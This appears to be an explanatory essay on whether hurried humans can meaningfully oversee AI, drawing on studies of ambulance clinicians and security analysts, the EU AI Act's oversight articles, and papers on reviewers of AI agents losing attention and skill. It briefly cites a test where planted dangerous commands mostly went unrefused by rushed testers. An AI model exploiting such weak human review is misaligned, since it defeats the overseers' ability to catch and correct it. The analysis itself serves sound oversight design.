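Ambulance crews have no rule for AI equivalent to the TCAS rule, and they seldom use AI during a call. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 US emergency medical clinicians, held in June and July 2025. Nine were paramedics and 16 were emergency medical technicians, with one to 35 years of experience. The interviews lasted 22 to 63 minutes and covered how the clinicians work under pressure, what technology they use and what they would want from AI.

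Nine of the 25 rejected the idea that people rise to the occasion in an emergency. "I think we follow the level of our training," one paramedic said. Under stress they rely on protocols for what to check and do next. Hou and colleagues cite a simulated cardiac emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well and later remembered less of the case. Clinicians also described tunnel vision, in which they concentrate on the most urgent treatment and miss other information.

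An AI could remind a crew of something they had overlooked, but it could also distract them from the patient. Fifteen clinicians worried that it would add to their mental load or disrupt their work, and four thought using it might take too long, especially if they had to verify its answers. Nineteen were concerned about its accuracy. Nine feared overreliance and loss of skill, particularly among less experienced colleagues.

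The information an AI receives may be wrong too. Nineteen clinicians said that details become distorted between the caller, the dispatcher and the crew. One had gone to calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. An aid that is accurate on complete hospital records could be much less reliable with these reports, so its accuracy in hospital would be a poor guide to how far an ambulance crew should trust it.

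Hou and colleagues recommend spoken output, so that clinicians can keep their eyes and hands on the patient, and prompts that follow the existing protocol. The AI should also show its clinical reasons and how certain it is. They suggest that it offer advice on less serious calls, but only collect data in the background during a cardiac arrest or major trauma.

The interviews give mixed support for that last idea. Hou and colleagues justify it partly by saying that clinicians rarely wanted AI during assessment and treatment at the scene. But 10 of the 11 clinician-suggested uses they list apply to those stages. One is a tool that double-checks the type and dose of a drug before the clinician gives it. It could stay silent unless it found a problem, so it would rarely interrupt.

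The clinicians were also imagining a perfectly accurate AI when they suggested these uses. The study shows what kind of help they would welcome, but not how much they would rely on a real system or whether it would improve their decisions. Hou and colleagues plan to test prototypes in training and simulations.

### Security operations centres

Analysts in a security operations centre decide which computer alerts may be signs of an attack. Their time pressure comes from the number of alerts. An analyst with 400 alerts in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each. Unlike a pilot with a collision warning, the analyst can spend ten minutes on a suspicious alert by dismissing others quickly.

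Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people, not all of them professional analysts, sort simulated alerts with an AI's help. Some accepted the AI's recommendations more and more readily and took less time over them. Others stayed sceptical after the AI made an early mistake, and kept checking and often overriding it even when it was later right. Participants also accepted recommendations more often when the wording was assertive.

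Malamas and Koutras conclude that early errors can cause lasting distrust, which is plausible and agrees with older findings on early failures. But they also report that every participant saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same AI behaviour. If so, everyone saw the early errors, and the difference between the two groups must come partly from the participants themselves.

### What European law requires

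Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

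These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. Its list of high-risk uses also leaves out systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, so the border officer's face-matching aid may well fall outside Article 14. Article 14 sets no minimum decision time for the systems it covers. A hospital could give clinicians an override button, warn them about automation bias and still leave them five seconds per case. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.

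### Is a hurried check still oversight?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that such duties often require more than people can do. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf and produce output faster than anyone can properly review it. Users approve one request after another until they stop paying attention. Governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little on whether they realistically can at each decision.

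Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing AI erodes the skills needed to oversee it, because people get less practice doing the work themselves. If lack of practice made an officer less accurate than the aid, as haste did in the earlier example with old photographs, the officer would do better to follow the aid, and would then get even less practice. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of work and from early studies of chatbots and coding agents, so it is uncertain how quickly screeners or controllers would lose their skills.

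*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) distinguishes a person who must approve every output from one who stands outside the process and can step in to correct it. It argues that approving outputs as a matter of routine provides no oversight. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, adds that meaningful review takes up the time the AI was supposed to save.

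Hurried people still provide some oversight. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, about 5 per cent of testers refused the dangerous one even after 50 or more requests. That is a very weak safeguard, but people may catch errors that an automated check misses. They can also notice when a system has failed completely, for instance when it gives the same answer for every traveller.

The policing argument is right about a single case but may not hold for a whole workload. If reviewing a case properly takes five minutes, 1,000 cases take 83 hours. Reviewing 100 of them properly and glancing at the rest for ten seconds each takes about 11 hours. This works well if the 100 cases include most of the serious errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends individual approval only for decisions that are high-value or involve vulnerable people, and lighter monitoring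 of everything else.

A weak human check can do harm if an organisation treats it as a strong one. Managers may neglect other safeguards because a person approves every decision, and that person may be blamed for errors they had no real chance of catching. Nine of the ambulance clinicians asked who would be liable, and one expected to be held responsible if an AI recommended the wrong protocol. An organisation should therefore measure how many planted errors its operators catch at their normal working speed, and rely on the human check only as far as that figure justifies.

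Mitchell and colleagues would keep human oversight and propose supporting it with deliberate pauses at important points, displays that help people regain their grasp of the situation, rotation between tasks, and practice that maintains skills. Most of these measures need time, which some workplaces can provide more easily than others. Pilots on a collision course have only seconds, so people have to do most of the thinking beforehand, when they write the rule and train the crews. At a border post or in a security operations centre, the pressure comes largely from staffing and workload, which managers can change. The same is true of military targeting when the target poses no immediate threat. Replacing 20-second reviews with ten-minute ones would require either 30 times as many reviewers or approving a thirtieth as many targets.
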